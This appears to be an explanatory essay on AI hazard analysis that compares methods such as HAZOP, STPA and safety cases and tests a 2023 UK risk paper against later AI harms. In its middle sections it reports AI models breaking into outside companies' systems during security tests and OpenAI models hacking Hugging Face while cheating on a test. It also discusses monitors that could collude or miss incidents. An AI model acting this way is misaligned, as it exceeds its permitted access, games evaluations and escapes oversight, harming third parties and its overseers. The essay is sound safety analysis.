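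The models were also weak at rating risks. The best scored 0.261 out of 1 on a measure that gives rare ratings as much weight as common ones, and a few simple rules beat five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. When asked to reason step by step, the models wrongly rated 41% of the hazards that needed special safety measures as needing none, up from 14.9% without that instruction.

All 3,000 cases in SAFARI concern the same malfunction, a car that produces drive force when it shouldn't, and the researchers told the models about it at the start. The test therefore can't show whether a model would have thought of the malfunction on its own.

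*Beyond Words* (2024) is more informative about omissions because it compared models with human experts and with a reference list of risks. The humans were more accurate. The models found a larger share of the listed risks, though the difference was not statistically significant. They also sometimes added valid risks missing from the list, which the human experts never did.

A model that is often wrong can still be worth using if a person checks its work. An engineer who discards 21 bad scenarios out of 34 loses perhaps an hour, and one of the other 13 may be a danger nobody on the team had thought of. Newer models should also do better than GPT-4o did. But instructions can narrow what a model produces. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), ChatGPT gave more relevant answers when the prompt explained STPA, but it correctly identified more unsafe actions with a general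 prompt.

The order in which engineers and the model list hazards probably matters too. Engineers who start from a model's draft may stop looking for hazards once they have corrected it. *The Competence Shadow* (2026), a paper on AI assistance in safety engineering, draws on older research into complacency among people who use automation. A team can reduce the danger by writing its own list first and then comparing it with the model's, although a model trained on the same textbooks the team learned from may miss the same hazards.

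### Why a general-purpose model is hard to analyse

According to guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence, a HAZOP needs a full description of the process, but a general-purpose model has no single design intent to describe. The same chatbot may draft a will and plan a child's birthday party, and inventing a character is useful for the party but a serious error in the will, so "other than intended" has no fixed meaning until someone says what the user wanted.

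According to *ARGOS* (2026), existing hazard methods start from a fixed list of a robot's functions, such as "navigate" and "lift". A home robot that takes spoken instructions may do both safely until somebody asks it to put a wet towel on an electric heater. The danger comes from the request, so engineers can't find it by studying the functions one at a time.

Analysts also have no drawing of a model to divide into nodes. Touzet and colleagues explain that developers fit billions or trillions of internal values to data and have no complete blueprint of the resulting logic. Nobody can point to the part of a language model that stops it from paying a forged invoice, the way an engineer can point to the valve that stops reverse flow.

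This matters less for the system around the model, which Mylius could diagram because the agent, its monitors, the human auditor and the file store are separate parts, though the inside of the agent remains a single box. But some of his boxes contain the same model. One monitor is a second copy of the agent it watches, and might collude with it. An analyst who treats the two as independent makes the same mistake as HAZOP teams that consider pumps failing one at a time and overlook a power cut that would stop them all.

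The third obstacle is that developers don't know who will use the model. A HAZOP team can invite the plant's operators, but a model's future users include people who have not yet heard of it and companies that will build it into their products. Ziosi and colleagues add that developers also need to consider misuse, and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. The boundary of the analysis is also unclear, because the same company may build, sell and use the model.

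### Which hazards, and who decides?

Ziosi and colleagues describe a proposal by Wisakanto and others (2025) that doesn't require analysts to know what an AI system is for. Analysts take the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and its affordances one by one, and trace how each could lead to harm. As with guide words, someone still has to think of how, for example, a system's knowledge of chemistry could lead to an injury.

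Touzet and colleagues want developers to adapt the older methods. Developers would write out complete scenarios, from hazard to harm, estimate the likelihood and severity of each, and revise those estimates as tests and incidents bring new evidence. Scores on capability tests would be one input to the estimates. Independent experts would audit the estimates, and a regulator would compare them with a limit set in advance. Touzet and colleagues also recommend research into AI whose behaviour developers can prove safe, because other dangerous industries use firm guarantees as well as probabilities to rule out their worst events.

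They warn that safety cases can't replace this work, since a safety case does not aim to build a comprehensive set of scenarios. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. In aviation and nuclear power, they write, a safety case rests on hazard analysis that starts before anyone builds the system and continues until it goes out of use. Aircraft safety depends on engineering decisions made throughout development as well as on test flights. AI researchers have borrowed the safety case but mostly apply it at release, when a developer reports that its tests found nothing too dangerous.

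Feakins and colleagues also find it unclear which hazardous events a safety case for frontier AI should cover. One influential proposal counts only catastrophes with thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Engineers would normally treat a model's slightly wrong learned goal as a hazard from the start, but under that proposal it may not count until someone can foresee it leading to a catastrophe. Feakins and colleagues ask who should decide such questions but don't answer. Their worked example covers two events, a model that hides its real goals and one that helps make weapons of mass destruction, and both were already on several companies' lists.

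In a trial at Google, two engineers working part-time for five months used STPA to find defects in an existing service, and an earlier analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Mylius cites the trial in response to developers who may object that such analysis takes too long. The service was ordinary software, though, and an AI company that releases a new model every few months may not want to wait five months for an analysis. Later analyses should be quicker, because much of the control structure stays the same from one model to the next.

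He proposes that an AI company try STPA on one threat model, with one or two people, and compare the results with the hazards its current methods have found. The company would record what the trial cost and how serious the new scenarios were. If it also counted the hazards that appeared on both lists, it could make a rough capture-recapture estimate of how many hazards both methods had missed.

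## Which AI harms since 2023 were missing from earlier lists?

Mylius's trial would compare two lists of things that have not happened yet. Enough AI harms have occurred since 2023 to try the accident investigators' test instead, by checking whether real harms were on a list someone wrote beforehand.

### Rules for a fair comparison

The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper written for the AI Safety Summit of autumn 2023, is a good list to test. It covers societal harms, misuse and loss of control. Eight outside experts commented on it, including Yoshua Bengio and Arvind Narayanan, who is much more sceptical than Bengio about catastrophic risks. The government updated the web page in April 2025, but the text still describes the AI of late 2023. *Frontier AI* doesn't claim to be complete, and says that "there are many risks we omit".

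The grader first describes each later harm in one sentence, then looks for it in the paper. A harm counts as named if the government described both the harm and roughly how it would come about. It gets the middle grade if only a broader label covers it, so that a reader would have had no particular reason to prepare for it. Otherwise it counts as absent.

Writing the description first gives some protection against hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable than it was. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff, who later worked on the fault-tree experiments, had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas. He told some that the British had won and others that the Gurkhas had. Each group tended to think that the ending it was given had been more likely all along. Someone who knows about the AI incidents of 2026 can similarly read a vague sentence from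 2023 as a forecast. The opposite mistake is to describe the harm so precisely that no list could have included it, for example by specifying which contractor made a mistake and in which month.

The grader also shouldn't pick only harms that the earlier lists missed, because then every list would fail, as every hazard and operability study (HAZOP) would if judged only by the accidents that followed. Four of the six cases below are therefore harms that the Government Office for Science reported in June 2026 as having already happened. The other two came to light over the next few months.

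| What happened | When | Grade against the 2023 paper |
|---|---|---|
| AI does most of the work in a spying campaign | 2025 | Named |
| An AI agent exploits a software flaw that nobody knew about | Disclosed in July 2026 | Named |
| North Koreans use AI to get jobs at big American companies | 2025 | Broader label |
| AI models attack outside companies during security tests | 2026 | Broader label |
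| People who turn to chatbots for emotional support come to harm | By 2025 | Broader label, at a stretch |
| An AI developer copies pirated books | Settlement in 2025 | Absent |

Six cases are too few to give a meaningful percentage. One government both wrote the 2023 paper and reported four of the harms, so it may have overlooked the same things both times. A harm missing from this paper may also appear on another list from the same autumn, such as the Government Office for Science's companion paper on future risks, which drew on more than 50 experts.

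### Two harms the government saw coming

In 2025 Anthropic reported a Chinese espionage campaign in which AI did 80 to 90% of the work. The campaign closely matches a possibility the UK government described two years earlier, that AI systems might come to "perform their own cyberattacks autonomously", with people supervising less at each step.

The government was also right to single out AI that generates and improves its own exploits, which are ways of using a software flaw to break into a system. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent reached the internet during a security test by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, adds that two OpenAI models then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models,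 while trying to cheat on the test.

The motive fits less well. In its chapter on loss of control, the government mostly discussed AI that tries to increase its own influence, either because it has unintended goals or because a criminal told it to. OpenAI's models were trying to get a better score. A company that watched only for AI seeking power could have missed this behavior.

The government was also right about the timing of ordinary crime using AI. According to a summary reproduced by Job Market Monitor (2023), it ranked cyberattacks, fraud, scams, impersonation and child sexual abuse images as the risks most likely to materialise by 2025.

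The terms "fraud" and "impersonation" also cover the North Korean operatives who used AI to get hired by Fortune 500 companies under false pretences. But the 2023 paper's examples were stolen passwords, cloned voices and fake kidnappings. A company that prepared for those would have taught its staff to distrust unexpected phone calls, but might never have checked a new remote programmer's identity.

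### Tests that reached real companies

Developers test how dangerous a model is by asking it to break into a practice target. They switch off the safeguards that normally make it refuse, so the main protection for everyone else is that the test has no connection to the internet.

That protection failed several times in 2026. In September, Anthropic described four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The instructions told the models that they were offline, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The same outside partner had built all four tests. In *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, Gold identifies the partner as Irregular and reports that a mistake by the firm put one of Meta's models online, where it broke into another company. Willison (2026) reports that Google's Gemini entered three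 companies' systems in May, also during a test by Irregular. The UK's AI Security Institute reported a further case, but the testers in that case had deliberately given the model internet access (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

In 2023 the UK government wrote at length about testing, warning that tests can't cover every situation and that developers have no agreed standards for them. But it treated tests as a way to learn about danger and did not consider that a test itself might hurt someone outside the company. Its entry on autonomous cyberattacks is broad enough to include the incidents but doesn't specifically describe them.

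These incidents were also missing from Anthropic's own pre-release tests, which the company admits "did not anticipate them". It had never run a security exercise in which some signs suggested a simulation, others suggested the real world, and the model could succeed only by going outside the exercise. Yet Anthropic does not consider this a new kind of misalignment. It blames biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and recklessness, in which it pursues a task even if this could do harm. Anthropic had reported milder forms of both in earlier models.

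Anthropic knew about each of the model's two faults, and misconfigured networks are a familiar problem, but nobody had tested all three together. HAZOP teams miss combinations of failures in much the same way.

Katie Moussouris, a security specialist whom Osmonbekov interviewed, found it striking that the companies had not anticipated such incidents better after testing agents for so long. Hindsight may have made the incidents look more predictable to her. She also complained that nobody was watching the models in real time. That criticism is harder to dismiss, because a company can watch a model it has told to break into systems without first guessing what will go wrong.

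Anthropic first found three incidents among 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. One incident involved four runs, so six runs went wrong, or about one in 23,500. This rate makes the models look safer than they were, because most runs didn't put them in the same position as the six that went wrong. When Anthropic simulated the circumstances of the worst incident, the model involved, Claude Mythos 5, did something severely harmful about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

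### A harm under the wrong headings

By 2026 the Government Office for Science knew of several high-profile cases of harm among people who had turned to AI for emotional support or company. The 2023 paper already contained most of what one needed to foresee this. It quoted a user of a companion chatbot who was "happily retired from human relationships", and it discussed sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear.

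But it used the chatbot user as evidence that AI could win people's trust and then manipulate them, which might help AI escape human control. It put sycophancy under the spread of bad information, where the danger was that users would end up with skewed or radical views. Neither passage covered what the chatbot might do to the user's own mental health. The closest remark was that AI had nudged users "towards harmful actions", which could include self-harm but doesn't mention dependence, so a strict grader would count this harm as absent.

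When a research company showed members of the public the government's first set of AI scenarios, some worried that relying on AI would damage mental health because people would have less contact with each other. Others feared a "depressed society". The Government Office for Science recorded these comments in a report dated January 2024. The comments came up in discussions of scenarios about dangerous open models and about fraud and misuse.

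This is some of the best evidence in the AI field for Sardar's view that different authors notice different things. But it is one remark among many, and the participants also expected things that have not happened, such as mass unemployment. The experts may also have known about the problem, even though they didn't put it on this list.

Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. The 2023 paper's chapter on risks mentions intellectual property only as something that hackers might steal, including the AI models themselves. Authors were already suing AI companies when the paper came out, so lack of imagination can't explain the omission. The government may have considered copyright a matter for the courts and outside the scope of a safety summit. The January 2024 scenario report does mention disputes over songs, films and novels made with AI.

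### The right danger at the wrong time

A list can name a danger and still fail if it dates the danger ten years too late, because few people will fund safeguards now that they don't expect to need until 2036. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own, and found that most had predicted slower progress than occurred.

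| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
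| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters (people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI researchers did better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that when they promised something in six months, one should have expected it in six to 18 months. AI 2027, which many readers thought absurdly fast, was among the most accurate forecasts. Events have moved 70 to 90% as quickly as it described.

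Todd gives two reasons for the errors in the earlier forecasts. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd often guessed halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one. Todd also misjudged how test scores grow. A rise from 2% to 4% looks tiny, but it is a doubling, and the next steps of the same size go to 8%, 16% and 32%. (This can't continue near 100%, where scores have to level off.)

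Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and so far they have been right, even though they underestimated what AI can do.

The choice of forecasts also matters. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades only the most prominent public predictions. By August it had settled five, and four had failed because AI had not done what was predicted by the stated date. One of those four was that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. A reader of the ledger would conclude that people overestimate AI progress, while a reader of Todd would conclude the opposite. Both can be true, because people become famous for bold predictions, while a forecasting panel also records cautious ones.

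### What changed between the two British scenario sets

The Government Office for Science reviewed its main uncertainties in 2026 and decided that they still covered what mattered. The separate axis for job losses did not introduce a new subject. Mostly, existing trends had gone further. Between March 2024 and February 2026, the length of software task that the best models could complete with about a 50% success rate rose from around four minutes to 12 hours. This 180-fold increase amounts to a doubling about every three months. At the seven-month doubling time that the OECD's scenario writers started from, the increase would have been only tenfold.

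The Office also reported that the largest technology companies more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025, that China became the leader in open models, and that American policy shifted from safety towards growth.

Its first scenarios included "turning points in 2025" that readers can now check. In the scenario about a disrupted workforce, a worldwide shortage of data centres pushes developers towards narrow AI that needs less computing power, and narrow products earn more. Neither happened, as developers kept building general systems and their revenues multiplied. In "AI 'Wild West'", by contrast, authoritarian states start selling cheap and capable AI around the world in 2025. In January of that year, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that had cost far less to train than its Western competitors' systems.

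The DeepSeek match is impressive, but as with Shell's oil prices, such a varied set of scenarios was likely to include something that came true. The failed turning points don't count as errors either, since the Office never claimed they would happen. They do show that it was possible to identify the right factor, the availability of computing power, and still imagine the wrong change in it.

### What incident records can't show

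Incident databases seem to be a ready source of cases for this kind of test. They can prove that something is possible, and they help analysts find accidents that happened elsewhere but that they had never considered, such as the Newark explosion, which was overlooked before Buncefield. They are much less useful for counting incidents.

The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, which uses AI to write its summaries, has at least two entries for the Meta case. According to *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026), no damage occurred. *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) instead describes changes to the other company's systems and counts them as harm to property. Anyone who adds up the monitor's entries will count this event twice.

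Even a careful database entry can become outdated. In July, Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures and thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models had reasoned their way to that belief despite considerable evidence against it. An entry written in August would probably list a contractor's mistake as the cause and leave out the model's misalignment.

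Many incidents never reach a database, or reach it late. One of Anthropic's four happened in January 2026, but the company found it only in August, when OpenAI's disclosure led it to search its old records. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, but Anthropic used Claude to review the 9.2 million suspicious transcripts, and Claude may share the blind spots of other AI models. Anthropic found that a monitor which reads a model's written reasoning would have missed the worst incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

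Slow harms are even harder to record, because a database entry needs an event and a date. If a law firm stops training juniors because AI does their work, and 15 years later has nobody who can check a difficult contract, the harm has no clear date. A researcher could find such a change in surveys or employment figures, but probably not in news reports, where most incident databases get their entries.

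A record of harms also omits those that have not happened yet. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) warns against what it calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. The Roman poet Lucretius observed that people take the biggest river they have seen to be the biggest there is. An AI developer that tested for every accident of 2026 and nothing else would make the same mistake.

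### Inventing catastrophes for insurers

Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team invent AI catastrophes and another estimate how much each would cost and how likely it is. They took the idea from terrorism insurance in the United States, where the government has insurers estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks. In one exercise, a car bomb spreads radioactive material from a specific street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The insurers are given the wind direction and must estimate their likely losses from damaged property, closed businesses and workers' medical bills.

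For AI, the first team would write detailed stories of this kind, and insurance underwriters would put numbers on them. Decision makers would then combine the results, and the process would repeat with new stories. Carpenter and colleagues divide all possible catastrophes into those nobody has imagined, those somebody has imagined but that have not happened, and those that have happened. Each round should move some catastrophes from the first group to the second, where underwriters can at least price them.

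Their mathematics begins with a standard insurance model. If N(t) catastrophes happen by time t, and the i-th costs Zᵢ, the total loss is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Suppose one of the stories is about a fault in a widely used AI model that stops payments at hundreds of banks. The underwriters think this would happen about once in 40 years and cost $8 billion on average, an expected loss of $200 million a year. An analyst who relied only on a ten-year record with no such failure would estimate the loss at zero, but even if the underwriters are right, there is a 78% chance of no failure in ten years.

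This goes further than Kaplan and Garrick's "other" row, because it takes scenarios out of that row one by one and gives each its own. Scenarios that nobody imagines remain in the "other" row, and the calculation can't measure how much they amount to. A long list of well-estimated catastrophes could easily make that amount seem small.

The underwriters' numbers are the weakest part of the proposal. They can estimate the damage from a bomb in Atlanta because they know what buildings cost and how far dust travels. They have no comparable data for an AI system that escapes its developer's control, and their estimate of its probability may be little more than a guess. Carpenter and colleagues want rich stories, with causes and possible remedies, and argue that spelling them out can also temper exaggerated fears of implausible events. The experiments on judgement suggest that the added detail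 could instead increase those fears. Keeping the writers and the underwriters independent, as the proposal recommends, should help somewhat because the underwriters have no reason to defend a story they didn't write, though reading it could still influence their estimates.

Insurers would also help by asking what their customers have in common, because they worry about many of them making a claim at once. An underwriter who looked at the big AI developers in 2025 might well have noticed that several used the same small company to build their most dangerous tests.
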